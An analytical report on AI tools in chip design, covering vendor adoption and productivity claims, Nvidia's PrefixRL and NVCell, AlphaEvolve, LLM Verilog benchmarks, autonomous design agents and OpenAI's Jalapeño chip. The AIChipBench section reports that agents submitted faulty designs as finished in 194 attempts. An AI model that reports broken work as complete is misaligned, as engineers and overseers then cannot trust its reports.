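Samsung announced the first commercial tape-out with DSO.ai in 2021. In Insider Monkey's *Synopsys Inc (NASDAQ:SNPS) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, Synopsys counts 100 tape-outs by the end of 2022, with nine of the ten largest chip companies among the users, and "well over 200" by the call in May 2023. The second hundred therefore took less than five months, while the first had taken more than two years. Quartr's *Synopsys (SNPS) Rosenblatt's 4th Annual Technology Summit* (2026), a summary of an investor event, gives a later count of over 400. The event probably took place well before the summary's date, because the summary describes some of Synopsys's generative AI tools as still in internal pilots.

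By late 2025 Synopsys was reporting users rather than chips, and one count can't be converted into the other. Futurum's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration* gives nearly 5,000 active users of Synopsys's whole family of AI tools at leading chip companies.

Cadence reported more than 1,000 tape-outs with Cerebrus in its results for the first quarter of 2025. According to I-Connect007's *Cadence Launches ChipStack AI Super Agent for Next-Gen Chip Design*, Cadence still gave "over 1,000" in 2026, and by then the figure covered several AI products, including one for verification. Use has probably kept growing, but these counts can't show by how much.

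The boldest adoption claim also comes from Cadence. *How to Plan Agentic AI Deployment for Chip Design* (Vasappanavara, April 2026) says that engineers now complete over half of advanced designs at 28 nm and below with AI assistance. The figure was already a year old. Cadence's *Chip Design Industry Reaches an AI Inflection Point* (2025) credits it to Bob O'Donnell of the research firm TECHnalysis. The method adds Cadence's own count to the tape-outs that other vendors have disclosed and spreads the total over estimated quarters, so the counts come from companies that sell the tools. The percentage also depends on how many chips the whole industry tapes out, which can't be worked out from the vendors' counts. Cadence's article also turns its 1,000 tape-outs into 1,000 customers, which must be a mistake. The claim also counts 28 nm as advanced, although factories have offered it since about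 2011.

A bigger problem is what counts as AI assistance. Digital Engineering 24/7's *Introducing Cadence Cerebrus AI Studio* (2025) notes that the original Cerebrus optimizes individual blocks of a chip. If a team tunes one of a large chip's dozens of blocks and lays out the rest as before, the chip can still count as AI-assisted, because the vendors' announcements set no minimum share. People also still wrote the specification and most of the code for these chips. Given how many of the largest companies had adopted DSO.ai by 2022, over half of new designs may well use a tuning program somewhere, but calling them "AI-designed" is misleading.

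### What the sellers claim

Synopsys's main claims are productivity gains of more than three times and up to 25% lower power. Both figures are best read as favorable results rather than averages. MarketBeat's *Synopsys Q2 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* summarizes an earlier version of the power claim as a range of 7% to 25%.

The productivity claims vary so much that they probably measure different things. Synopsys claimed gains of up to 20 times in 2022, and MFG Robots' *Cadence Launches ML‑Driven Cerebrus Tool to Boost Chip Design Productivity* repeats Cadence's launch claim of up to 10 times. STMicroelectronics reported a threefold gain in "PPA exploration productivity", roughly how fast engineers could try out alternative layouts, on a single Arm processor core. Cadence describes a customer that cut one stage of a 6 nm networking chip from six weeks to two and calls this a tenfold productivity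 improvement. The calendar time fell only threefold, so the tenfold figure presumably counts engineers' hours. In a 24-month project, the four weeks saved would be about 4% of the schedule.

The gains in area and power are more concrete. The memory maker SK hynix reported 15% less cell area on one project with DSO.ai, which made the whole chip 5% smaller. Cadence reported in 2022 that MediaTek had used Cerebrus to shrink a chip by 5% and cut its power by more than 6%. SemiAnalysis' *EDA Market Primer* points out that even a 5% saving in area yields 5% more chips per wafer, which saves millions of dollars at scale. Those savings alone could explain why companies adopted the tuners so quickly, even if their projects finished hardly any sooner.

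All these figures come from the sellers or from customers they chose to quote, and the announcements do not describe the manual work used as the baseline. A convincing test would give an engineer, a random search and the tuning program the same number of runs on the same block. Confidential designs and licence terms would make such a test hard to publish for a commercial chip, as they did with Google's blind test of AlphaChip.

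Vendors have since begun adding agents to the same tools. Synopsys (2026) announced in April that it was working with the foundry TSMC on "agentic run assistance" in its main layout software.

### PrefixRL and the design of adders

Nvidia's PrefixRL changes the circuit itself, which a tuning program never does. It works on the adder, one of the most common components in a processor.

When a computer adds two binary numbers, each column may need a carry from the columns to its right. A column generates a carry ($g = 1$) if both of its digits are 1, and passes on an incoming carry ($p = 1$) if exactly one of them is. The circuit can merge two neighbouring groups of columns, left and right, into one larger group:

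$$(g_L, p_L) \circ (g_R, p_R) = (g_L \lor (p_L \land g_R),\; p_L \land p_R)$$

In words, the merged group produces a carry if the left part generates one, or if the right part generates one and the left part passes it on. The brackets in a chain of merges can go anywhere without changing the result. For four columns $x_3$ to $x_0$, two possible arrangements are

$$x_3 \circ (x_2 \circ (x_1 \circ x_0)) \quad \text{and} \quad (x_3 \circ x_2) \circ (x_1 \circ x_0)$$

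The first arrangement takes three merges, one after another. The second does two merges at the same time and then a third, so it finishes in two steps. But the adder also needs the carry into each of the other columns, and the second arrangement needs a fourth merge to produce $x_2 \circ (x_1 \circ x_0)$. Faster adders therefore tend to be larger. A 32-bit adder has 465 optional merges, so there are at most $2^{465}$, or about $10^{140}$, possible circuits.

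In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to search this space. The network starts from one of two textbook adders, the one with the fewest merges or the one with the fewest steps, and adds or removes one merge at a time. After each change, the software fills in any missing merges so the circuit always adds correctly. It then runs a synthesis tool on the new circuit with four speed targets and measures the area and delay. The reward is the reduction in each. The team trained separate versions with 15 weightings of area against delay, which produced a range of adders from small to fast.

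Synthesis took about 36 seconds for each 64-bit adder, and training needed 500,000 steps. With 192 synthesis processes running in parallel, training took five days.

PrefixRL's 32-bit adders were up to 16.0% smaller than the best earlier designs with the same delay, and its 64-bit adders were up to 30.2% smaller. The largest savings came at demanding speed targets. Over most of the range of speed targets, the 32-bit adders were 2% to 8% smaller. The 64-bit adders were 12% to 20% smaller in the middle of the range, where speed and size are reasonably balanced.

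Roy and colleagues then checked whether the gains depended on the open-source tool used in training. They synthesized seven of the adders with a commercial tool for an industrial 8 nm process. The PrefixRL adders were smaller and faster than the tool's own adders at every speed target except the most demanding one. This is good evidence that the designs carry over to industrial conditions. The researchers did not optimize power because simulating it takes too long. They also assumed that all the input bits arrive at the same moment, which is often untrue inside a real chip.

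Another of their experiments shows how much the score matters. They trained a second version on a simple formula that counts each merge as one unit of area and estimates its delay from the number of merges it feeds. This version's designs scored better on the formula than published designs from simulated annealing. After synthesis, however, both sets of designs lost to older adders that had scored worse on the formula. AlphaChip's proxy cost failed in much the same way, but synthesizing an adder takes seconds, so Nvidia could train on the synthesis results instead of a proxy.

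It is less clear whether reinforcement learning was essential. Roy and colleagues argue that annealing could not use a score that takes so long to compute, because it makes its changes one after another. But Cheng and colleagues ran 80 annealing searches in parallel in their AlphaChip tests. At 17 seconds per 32-bit adder, a 10,000-step search would take about two days, so a comparison with annealing using the same score looks feasible, but Roy and colleagues did not run one.

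### NVCell and the layout of standard cells

Nvidia also automated a lower-level job, drawing the standard cells. A library for one manufacturing process contains thousands of these ready-made gates, and large companies employ teams to draw them. All cells in a library have the same height, so the goal is to make each one as narrow as possible without breaking the foundry's geometric rules.

*NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) splits the work into placing the transistors and wiring them. Simulated annealing places the transistors in two rows, and a neural network predicts whether the wiring will fit. A genetic algorithm then generates many candidate wirings and combines parts of the better ones. Most candidates break some rules, so a program trained with reinforcement learning adds small pieces of metal until the violations disappear. The researchers trained this program on a single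 cell, and it worked on every other cell they tried. They attribute this to rule violations being local patterns that look much the same from one cell to the next.

The researchers ran NVCell on an industrial library of more than 1,000 cells and used separate software to check the layouts against the rules. Over 92% passed. Most cells took seconds or minutes to lay out, and the largest took a couple of hours. Of the cells NVCell completed, 15% were narrower than the library version, under 2% were wider, and the rest were the same width. NVCell had a slight advantage in this comparison because the library's designers had not aimed for minimum width in every cell. But the narrower cells included some important arithmetic cells and flip-flops, which store one bit each. The test covered only cells with a single pair of transistor rows, and the researchers reported width but not speed or power.

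NVCell also has a second placement program, trained with reinforcement learning on annealing's results. On cells it had not seen, it matched the cell width annealing achieved 84% of the time, or 91% with further training on each cell. It took seconds, while annealing could take over an hour on complicated cells. Public tests of AlphaChip found the opposite about the learned method's speed.

Later work uses language models. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) has a language model suggest which transistors to keep together, and reports cells up to 19.4% smaller in a 2 nm process. Every layout passed the rule checks. The test used a selection of complex cells, so the result is not comparable with NVCell's figures for a whole library. *TOPCELL* (2026) applies language models to an earlier step, deciding how to connect the transistors within a cell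 before layout.

### AlphaEvolve and the TPU

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves code of any kind, including a chip's RTL. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions go into a database that the models draw on for their next attempts.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system rewrote part of the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, the main job of a TPU. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but the rewrite removed unnecessary bits. To illustrate, a circuit that adds four 8-bit numbers needs only a 10-bit output because the total can never exceed 1,020. A 12-bit output would waste two wires and the logic that drives them.

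PrefixRL's software allows only circuits that add correctly, but a language model that edits Verilog can easily break the circuit. AlphaEvolve's change therefore had to pass verification, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that TPU designers confirmed it was correct. Google then added it to the design of an upcoming TPU.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in TPU design. In it, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. Neither announcement gives the area or power saved. The best evidence that the changes were worthwhile is that Google's chip designers accepted them, since they had good reason to reject a risky edit with no benefit.

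## Language models that write, check and lay out circuits

AlphaEvolve improves circuits that engineers have already designed. Other language models write circuits from a description in plain English, and since late 2025 agents have taken some of these designs through to a layout. Models now solve nearly all the short coding exercises that researchers set in 2023. Whole designs are much harder, and in a November 2026 test that ran from specification to layout, only a quarter of the digital designs passed.

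### From short exercises to whole designs

In 2023 a New York University project called Chip-Chat produced a small 8-bit processor through a conversation between a hardware engineer and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 wrote all the Verilog, the engineer steered it and reported errors, and the team sent the design to a factory. The same year Nvidia described ChipNeMo, a group of language models that it had trained further on its own design documents and code. The models answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts for design tools and summarized bug reports, but did not design chips.

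Nvidia researchers also published VerilogEval in 2023, a benchmark of 156 small exercises such as counters and simple controllers. A program compiles and tests each answer. GPT-4 passed a little over 40% of the exercises at the first attempt on the version with descriptions written by people. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) reports that the leading systems now score above 95% on VerilogEval and on RTLLM, a similar benchmark.

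The 95% is a "pass@k" score, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and Youngman and colleagues do not say how many attempts it allows. This matters because extra attempts can raise a score a lot. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Allowing five attempts would raise the score of a system that succeeds half the time to 97%. But in 2023 GPT-4 solved only about 60% of the exercises even with ten attempts, so extra attempts cannot explain most of the improvement since then.

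Scores are far lower on work that resembles an engineer's job. Youngman and colleagues report pass rates between 3% and 34% for writing formal properties, building test programs and designing in several steps. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent on a newer benchmark, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%. Nvidia developed the benchmark with ChipAgents, a startup that sells chip-design automation. ChipAgents made the test difficult on purpose, so the score is a better measure of how much agents could still improve than of how often this one would succeed on a typical task.

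Research has moved from single answers to agents. Liu and colleagues count one published agent system for chip design in 2023, 25 in 2024, 46 in 2025 and 43 in the first eight months of 2026.

### One processor, from specification to layout

Verkor's agent Design Conductor built VerCore, a small processor, in December 2025. The agent consists of language models and a program that lets them run commands, edit files and hand subtasks to other copies of themselves. Krishna and colleagues say these three abilities are generally enough.

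The agent started from a 219-word specification for a processor that runs RISC-V, a free instruction set, and handles instructions in five stages, with five instructions in progress at once. The clock had to reach 1.6 gigahertz, and an instruction could take no more than 1.5 clock ticks on average. The agent also received Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

First the agent wrote a design proposal and had a copy of itself review it. For the multiplier, the reviewer traced seven situations tick by tick, such as a multiplication followed by an instruction that needs its result. It approved the design but raised two major concerns and three minor ones. The agent then wrote the RTL for each module along with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a circuit and checks the outputs. The agent repaired each module until it passed.

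Next the agent joined the modules, ran test programs on the simulated processor and compared every result with Spike's. In one run the processor stored its third value in register 5, whereas Spike had stored a different value in register 2. The agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table, wrote a short Python script to search it and worked backwards from the wrong value.

The fault was in how the processor handled jumps, which are instructions to continue from another place in the program. By the time VerCore had carried out the jump, it had already fetched the next instruction in line. It should have discarded that instruction, but instead ran it and wrote to register 5. The agent changed the logic and ran the tests again, much as a human engineer would when debugging.

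Once the test programs passed, the agent ran synthesis and layout with OpenROAD, a set of open-source design tools, and read the timing reports. When a path was too slow, it changed the RTL, for example by building a multiplier that spreads its work over four clock ticks. It also laid out several complete versions of the processor that handled branches differently, and found that one losing a tick on each taken branch could run fast enough.

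Krishna and colleagues stopped the agent after 12 hours. Its best design ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target, and had roughly the same benchmark score as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011.

The agent also made mistakes that an experienced designer would not. Verilog describes parts that all operate at the same time, but the models sometimes treat it as a program that runs line by line. At one point the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. Krishna and colleagues blame the large amount of ordinary software in the models' training data. This is plausible, since Youngman and colleagues report that hardware code makes up less than 0.1% of public code. The agent eventually corrected these errors using the timing reports, but this took extra time and computing.

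The specification also had to be very precise. Without the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor, because none of its measurements showed that the design was poor.

Feedback of this kind seems to matter more than any other part of an agent. ChipOmni, an agent from the University of Science and Technology of China, has separate mechanisms for repairing failed designs, looking up background knowledge and learning from earlier attempts. Wang, Mao and colleagues (*ChipOmni*, 2026) switched these on one at a time, and repair gave the largest gain on all three benchmarks. With all three mechanisms on, the share of RTLLM tasks solved rose by 26 percentage points.

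### Why passing tests does not prove a design correct

One circuit ChipOmni repaired was an adder for 64-bit numbers. The adder's first version split each number into four 16-bit slices, added the slices in pairs, and then summed the four results as if they all had the same place value. The same mistake in decimal would be to split 1,200 + 34 into two-digit slices and add 12 to 34, which gives 46 instead of 1,234.

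The tests caught this error, and ChipOmni replaced the slices with a single full-width addition. It also delayed both the result and the signal that marks it as valid by four clock ticks, so that they arrive together. A testbench that tried only numbers below 65,536 would have passed the broken adder, because the upper slices of such numbers are all zero and the faulty method then gives the right answer.

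Random 64-bit numbers would expose that fault almost at once, but they would miss others. Suppose that an adder fails only when a carry starts in the lowest column and travels through all the others. With random inputs, the lowest column generates a carry a quarter of the time, and each of the other 63 passes it on half the time. The chance that a random test triggers the fault is

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{63} = 2^{-65}$$

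or about 1 in 37 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, such a case would come up about once in 1,200 years. An engineer who knows how adders work would test it deliberately, and an agent may do so too. The danger lies in the cases that nobody thinks of.

Formal verification can rule out such faults without trying the inputs one by one. In the form called equivalence checking, software compares a new circuit $f$ with a trusted reference $g$. It builds a logical formula that is true only if the two circuits give different outputs, and a solver looks for an input $x$ that makes it true:

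$$\exists x : f(x) \neq g(x)$$

If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two circuits always agree. For circuits with memory, the software must also cover every sequence of inputs, which is one reason it struggles with large designs.

In practice, the two kinds of check give very different results. Youngman and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2% of model-written designs that had passed their tests then failed an equivalence check. The share must depend on how thorough the tests were, so it would not apply to every benchmark, but it suggests that scores based only on tests can be far too high.

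An equivalence check needs a trusted reference, and a new design usually has none. *ChipArc* (2026) describes some ways around this for benchmark tasks. If the task is to tidy up working code, the original code can serve as the reference. If the task is to fix a bug that the benchmark's makers inserted, the reference can be the code from before they inserted it. If two separate attempts both pass the tests, the software can compare them, and any disagreement means that at least one is wrong.

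For a new design, engineers instead write properties for the solver to prove, such as "the result appears four ticks after the inputs". A proof shows only that the design has the stated properties, and models are not yet good at writing properties. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni write them for 83 real designs, then inserted faults into the designs. The properties caught 18.3% of the faults, compared with 10.2% for those written by the underlying model alone.

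Testbenches written by models have a similar weakness. With GPT-4o, now an old model, nearly 98% of ChipOmni's testbenches compiled, but only 56% accepted a correct design, and about 50% gave the same verdicts as an expert's testbench on faulty designs. With five attempts per task, the last figure rose to 73%. It would have reached 97% if the attempts had been independent, so the failures must be concentrated in tasks where trying again seldom helps. Someone would also have to work out which of the five testbenches to trust.

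Researchers have tried to solve that problem by comparing many attempts. CorrectBench, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues review, generates a set of imperfect designs from the same specification. If a testbench finds the same mismatch in most of them, the method treats the testbench as wrong and repairs it. This raised the share of acceptable testbenches from 52% to 70%, and a later method reached 72%. Comparing attempts cannot help when the model misreads the specification the same way every time, because the designs and the testbench will then contain the same mistake. VerCore avoided this problem because people had independently written Spike, but few new products start with such a complete reference.

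### Benchmarks from specification to layout

The newest benchmarks require an agent to run the design tools itself. *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers the second half of the design process, from finished RTL to the layout file that goes to the foundry. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026), published in November, covers the whole process.

IC-Atlas has 24 digital tasks and nine analog ones. Digital circuits work with ones and zeros, while analog circuits, such as amplifiers, handle continuously varying voltages. The agent must turn a specification into a physical layout, choosing the circuit's structure, the tool settings and, in the analog tasks, the device sizes. Separate software then tests whether the circuit works and whether the layout passes its physical checks. It also analyses the timing and power of digital circuits after layout, and repeats the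 simulation of analog circuits with the unwanted electrical effects of the actual wires included.

Six agents made 396 runs, and 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. These figures are consistent with each agent attempting every task twice, which would mean 72 of 288 digital runs and 38 of 108 analog runs succeeded. The benchmark has only nine analog tasks, so the higher analog rate may reflect which tasks it includes.

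The failed runs had three common problems. Agents did not account for how a decision at one stage affects another. They lost working designs, or improvements they had already made, while trying to improve further. Sometimes they diagnosed a fault correctly but could not repair it. Successful runs often improved substantially on the benchmark's baseline designs.

The second score in IC-Atlas measures how efficiently an agent improves its design. It adds up the quality of the best verified design so far over the run's processor time, and is reduced if many of the saved versions failed their checks. An agent that finds a good design early and keeps its versions valid will therefore score higher than one that reaches the same quality at the last moment. This is a sensible measure for a company that pays for tool licences and has a deadline.

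*AIChipBench* (2026) tested four agents on writing and improving the RTL for a circuit that runs a language model, within a fixed division into modules. Of 1,536 attempts, 571 (37%) ended without a correct design. The worst agent failed in 48% of its attempts and the best in 23%. In 194 of the failures, the agent submitted a faulty design as finished. In the other 377, it reached a limit while its code was still failing.

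In one of those attempts, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began with a correct design that produced 3.999 tokens (word fragments) per second. When it reached its limit on tool calls, its design failed the correctness checks and was slower, at 3.803 tokens per second. A few lines of ordinary software that saved the best verified version would have prevented this loss, so some of the failures in these benchmarks may be easy to fix. The 194 faulty submissions are more worrying, because a company can guard against them only with better checks.

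These pass rates are not comparable because the tasks differ so much, but on all of them current agents fail often enough that every result needs an independent check.

### Processors that agents have built

Demonstrations by developers look much better than the benchmarks, partly because developers choose what to show. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor 2.0* that they tried the new version of their agent on many tasks, but they present four and give no success rate. The demonstrations do show how far an agent can get when a run goes well.

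| Design | Agent | Clock speed | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a processor | Design Conductor | 1.48 GHz | Layout in an academic 7 nm model, not manufactured |
| VerTQ, a circuit for running language models | Design Conductor 2.0 | 0.125 GHz | Layout for a reprogrammable chip, tested in simulation |
| A processor with memory and peripherals | ChipOmni | 0.025 GHz | Layout that passed signoff checks, not manufactured |

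VerCore exists only in simulation, and Tom's Hardware notes that no factory uses the 7 nm process the agent designed it for. Researchers created that process model for teaching and experiments, so the 1.48 GHz figure is an estimate. The layout also leaves out the processor's caches, which take up much of the area in most commercial processors.

Some engineers objected that the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. The objection is reasonable, because a five-stage processor is a standard student exercise and many versions are online, though Krishna and colleagues call it specious. Their better answer is VerTQ, a hardware design that carries out TurboQuant, Google's method for shrinking a language model's working memory by a factor of about four. The Verkor team knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent could not have copied a finished design, though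 it could still draw on known designs for the parts.

For VerTQ, the agent received a short brief, the research papers and an existing software version. Over 80 hours it chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and fitted the design to a large reprogrammable chip. The circuit has 5,129 arithmetic units. The agent also found that a formula it had used to compute exponentials was too inaccurate for some inputs, and replaced it with a more precise one. The team had few simulation servers, so the full test used a text of only 64 tokens, while people routinely give language models many thousands.

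For another of the four designs, a unit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers, the agent generated 918,000 tests, and most of the computing went into verification. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, so the agent tried roughly one pair in 20 trillion. Many of the tests targeted known difficult cases, which makes them more valuable than that fraction suggests, but they do not prove that the design is correct.

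ChipOmni's processor is slower but more complete, with memory, a timer and several connections to the outside world. The agent began with a minimal processor, extended it to five stages and then added the other parts. The work took 16 planning sessions, in which the agent resolved 12 recorded problems, from syntax errors to settings for the layout tools. Nobody intervened after the start. The final layout has about 224,000 standard cells in 5.42 square millimetres and passed the checks for geometry, wiring and timing.

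The timing target was easy. At 25 megahertz each clock tick lasts 40 nanoseconds, and the slowest path finished almost 24 nanoseconds early, so the circuit could probably have run more than twice as fast. The design therefore hardly tested whether the agent could deal with timing problems, and VerCore is better evidence of that. Wang and colleagues plan to have their processor manufactured. They say they have not yet systematically examined safeguards against unintended actions by an agent with long unsupervised access to files and tools.

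None of the three designs has been manufactured, although the much simpler Chip-Chat processor was sent for manufacture in 2023 with an engineer guiding every step. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a project that got closer to real hardware than those three. Agents improved a simple RISC-V processor and ran it on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA). A person was again in charge, setting the goals, proposing directions such as running several instructions at once, approving the work and deciding when to stop. GPT models or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 planned and reviewed, and a cheaper model from Alibaba's Qwen family did most of the implementation. The records list 115 simulations, the least demanding check, by the agents doing the implementation, along with 40 complete layouts for the FPGA and four runs on the physical board, the slowest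 check.

Sources disagree about whether agents can handle designs of commercial size. Youngman and colleagues report that performance falls sharply as designs grow, and cite a case of complete failure beyond roughly 3,500 lines of code. Krishna and colleagues say that code with millions of lines posed no particular problem, and that their agent fixed faults in a much more complex 13-stage processor. Youngman's result probably comes from weaker models, while Krishna's claims come from a company with a product to sell, which published no measurements to support them. Fixing a fault in a large working design is also easier than writing the design. The evidence suggests that agents can find their way around large designs, but nobody has shown publicly that they can create one.

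### What the vendors' agents do

The three largest vendors of design software all offer agents, and Liu and colleagues summarize what each company says its products do. Cadence's ChipStack writes testbenches, runs large sets of tests, finds the causes of failures and repairs the RTL. Its companion product, AgentStack, coordinates agents for layout and analog design. Synopsys's AgentEngineer writes RTL from a specification, checks its style, generates tests for each unit and runs the verification tools repeatedly. Siemens' Fuse directs agents across chip design, circuit boards and the final checks before manufacture. Siemens also sells a set of agents for verification, and Design And Reuse's *Siemens Automates Chip Design with AI Agents* describes agents that check and fix designs overnight.

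In September 2026, Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a platform for designing chips autonomously. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that it has seven specialized agents, which can work alongside a customer's own models, data and agents. Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of the year, so there is little experience with it yet.

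Researchers and vendors often describe such products by levels of autonomy, as carmakers do for self-driving cars. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) uses a scale from L0 to L5, where an assistant that suggests code is at L2 and agents start at L3. Synopsys has its own five-level scale. These scales rank systems by how much they do without help, not by how often they get the right result. An agent that takes every IC-Atlas task from specification to layout alone would still rank near the top even if it failed three times out of four.

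The vendors' performance claims are about single steps. Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* reports Cadence's claim that ChipStack makes RTL validation more than 40 times faster and cuts a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. The two numbers are consistent, since a fortieth of five weeks is 21 hours. But the article does not describe the design, the number of engineers or the bugs each method found. A faster loop is useful only if it finds the same bugs, and the tests of model-written testbenches suggest that it might not.

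All of these agents still rely on older tools for the engineering calculations. ChipStack's agents run Cadence's existing simulator and its formal checker, Jasper. Design Conductor used OpenROAD to lay out VerCore, and ChipOmni used it to route wires. In one ChipOmni run, the router removed 82,385 rule violations in seven passes. The language model decides what to run, reads the reports and edits the code. Xu and colleagues think this division should continue, with agents interpreting specifications and planning repairs while conventional tools handle simulation and synthesis, because models are slow and expensive at jobs that a script can do.

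This arrangement gives the vendors an advantage over newcomers, since an agent from any company needs trustworthy tools to check its work. Agents also add to the demand for simulation, because an agent that tries ten versions of a design has to simulate all ten. A shortage of simulation servers already limited Verkor's tests of VerTQ.

Engineers still have to decide whether a result is good enough to manufacture, because a serious mistake means revising the chip and manufacturing it again. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck for Design Conductor 2.0. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the main limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts.

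## How much sooner chip projects finish

There is much less evidence that whole projects finish sooner than there are vendors' figures for single steps. The most detailed case is OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which by the fairest count reached tape-out roughly twice as fast as a normal project. OpenAI's language models were only one of several reasons. In surveys of the whole industry, more projects ran late in 2024 than in 2020, and far fewer produced a first chip good enough to put into production.

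### Jalapeño's two clocks

Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs language models after they are trained. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom, which turns customers' designs into chips a factory can make. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the two companies had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, credits OpenAI with halving the typical development time.

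In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. Both this figure and OpenAI's nine months can be right, because OpenAI's engineers counted from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an industry conference in August. They had settled on an architecture concept in late 2024, before the nine months began.

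People in the industry usually say that a leading-edge chip takes two to three years to design. Jalapeño's advantage over that norm depends heavily on the starting point:

| Clock starts at | Approximate date | Months to tape-out | Compared with 24 to 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 | 16 | 1.5 to 2.25 times faster |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | 12 | 2 to 3 times faster |
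| First RTL | February 2025 | 9 | 2.7 to 4 times faster |

The comparison is fair only if both projects are timed from the same event. Suppose a conventional project takes 30 months from first hiring to tape-out and, like Jalapeño, spends the first seven on recruitment and architecture. Timed from first hiring, Jalapeño took 16 months and was 1.9 times as fast (30/16). Timed from the first RTL, it took nine months and was 2.6 times as fast (23/9). Dividing 30 by 9 to get 3.3 is an error, because it counts the seven months of preparation for the conventional chip but not for Jalapeño.

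According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for a chip of this class. Jalapeño took about 12 months, so it was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an already fast project. This is probably the best single estimate, although "concept" is a loose term and Futurum does business with many technology companies.

The team may not have started from scratch in early 2025. TechSpot reported that year, before the tape-out, that OpenAI expected to send its first chip design to the foundry TSMC within months. Industry sources said that design could train models, whereas Jalapeño is for inference. Either the plans changed or the sources were describing an earlier design. If there was an earlier design, the team had already practised on it before the nine months began.

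A project's measured length also depends on which milestone counts as the end. A summary line in OpenAI's announcement gives nine months "from design to production", but the chip was still far from production at tape-out. Another nine months passed before Shan and colleagues published the first benchmark results, which came from engineering samples. They expect production to increase gradually through 2027, with most output near the end of the year. On that schedule, the project would take well over three years from first hiring to large-volume production. In December 2026 OpenAI was still negotiating where to install some of the chips, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*.

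### What OpenAI's models contributed

The models used on Jalapeño were much weaker than today's. A Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November 2026 technical report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), dates the first use of GPT-4o on the chip to early 2025. OpenAI released two stronger models, o3 and GPT-5, in April and August of that year, in time for the later months of the project. The engineers told the August conference that they had also used an internal model. Shan and colleagues list GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that helped design the chip, but it dates from 2026. OpenAI could have used it for Jalapeño's software or a revised version of the chip, but not for the design it taped out in November 2025.

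At the conference, OpenAI credited AI assistance with reducing the area of the vector units by 8% and of the matrix engine by 10%. The matrix engine does the multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation, and the vector units handle most of the other arithmetic. The November report gives the same figure for the matrix engine but 13% for the vector units. Its figures cover only the area of standard cells, which may explain the difference. If cells made up about 60% of the vector units' area and memory most of the rest, a 13% cut in cell area would shrink the units by about 8%.

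The savings came from rewriting small arithmetic circuits. 凤凰网 reports that one new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder saved about the same area without becoming slower. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements, so this evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most claims about AI-designed circuits.

Local gains shrink when engineers measure a larger part of the chip, much as speeding up one step shortens the whole project by a smaller percentage. According to ServeTheHome, one of the multipliers improved by 56% over a human baseline, but the matrix engine as a whole became only 10% smaller. Shan and colleagues say the comparison was with the "initial blocks". If those were first drafts, OpenAI's engineers would have improved them anyway, so some of the 10% would have come without AI.

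A smaller multiplier makes the chip cheaper or leaves room for more arithmetic units, but it does not make the project finish sooner. The evidence that the models saved time is mostly testimony. According to All About Circuits, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that how much the models shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us". Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, has described engineers starting hundreds of agents that run verification, timing and area jobs overnight, read the logs and adjust the tools' settings. This could plausibly save time, because a person would otherwise not look at the results until the next morning. But Ho was describing how the team works in general, and it is not clear how much of this was possible in 2025.

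The engineers also said that they accepted major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. Teams normally stop making improvements well before the freeze, because somebody has to redo the checks after a late change. If agents reduced the work of redoing them, OpenAI could overlap design and verification for longer.

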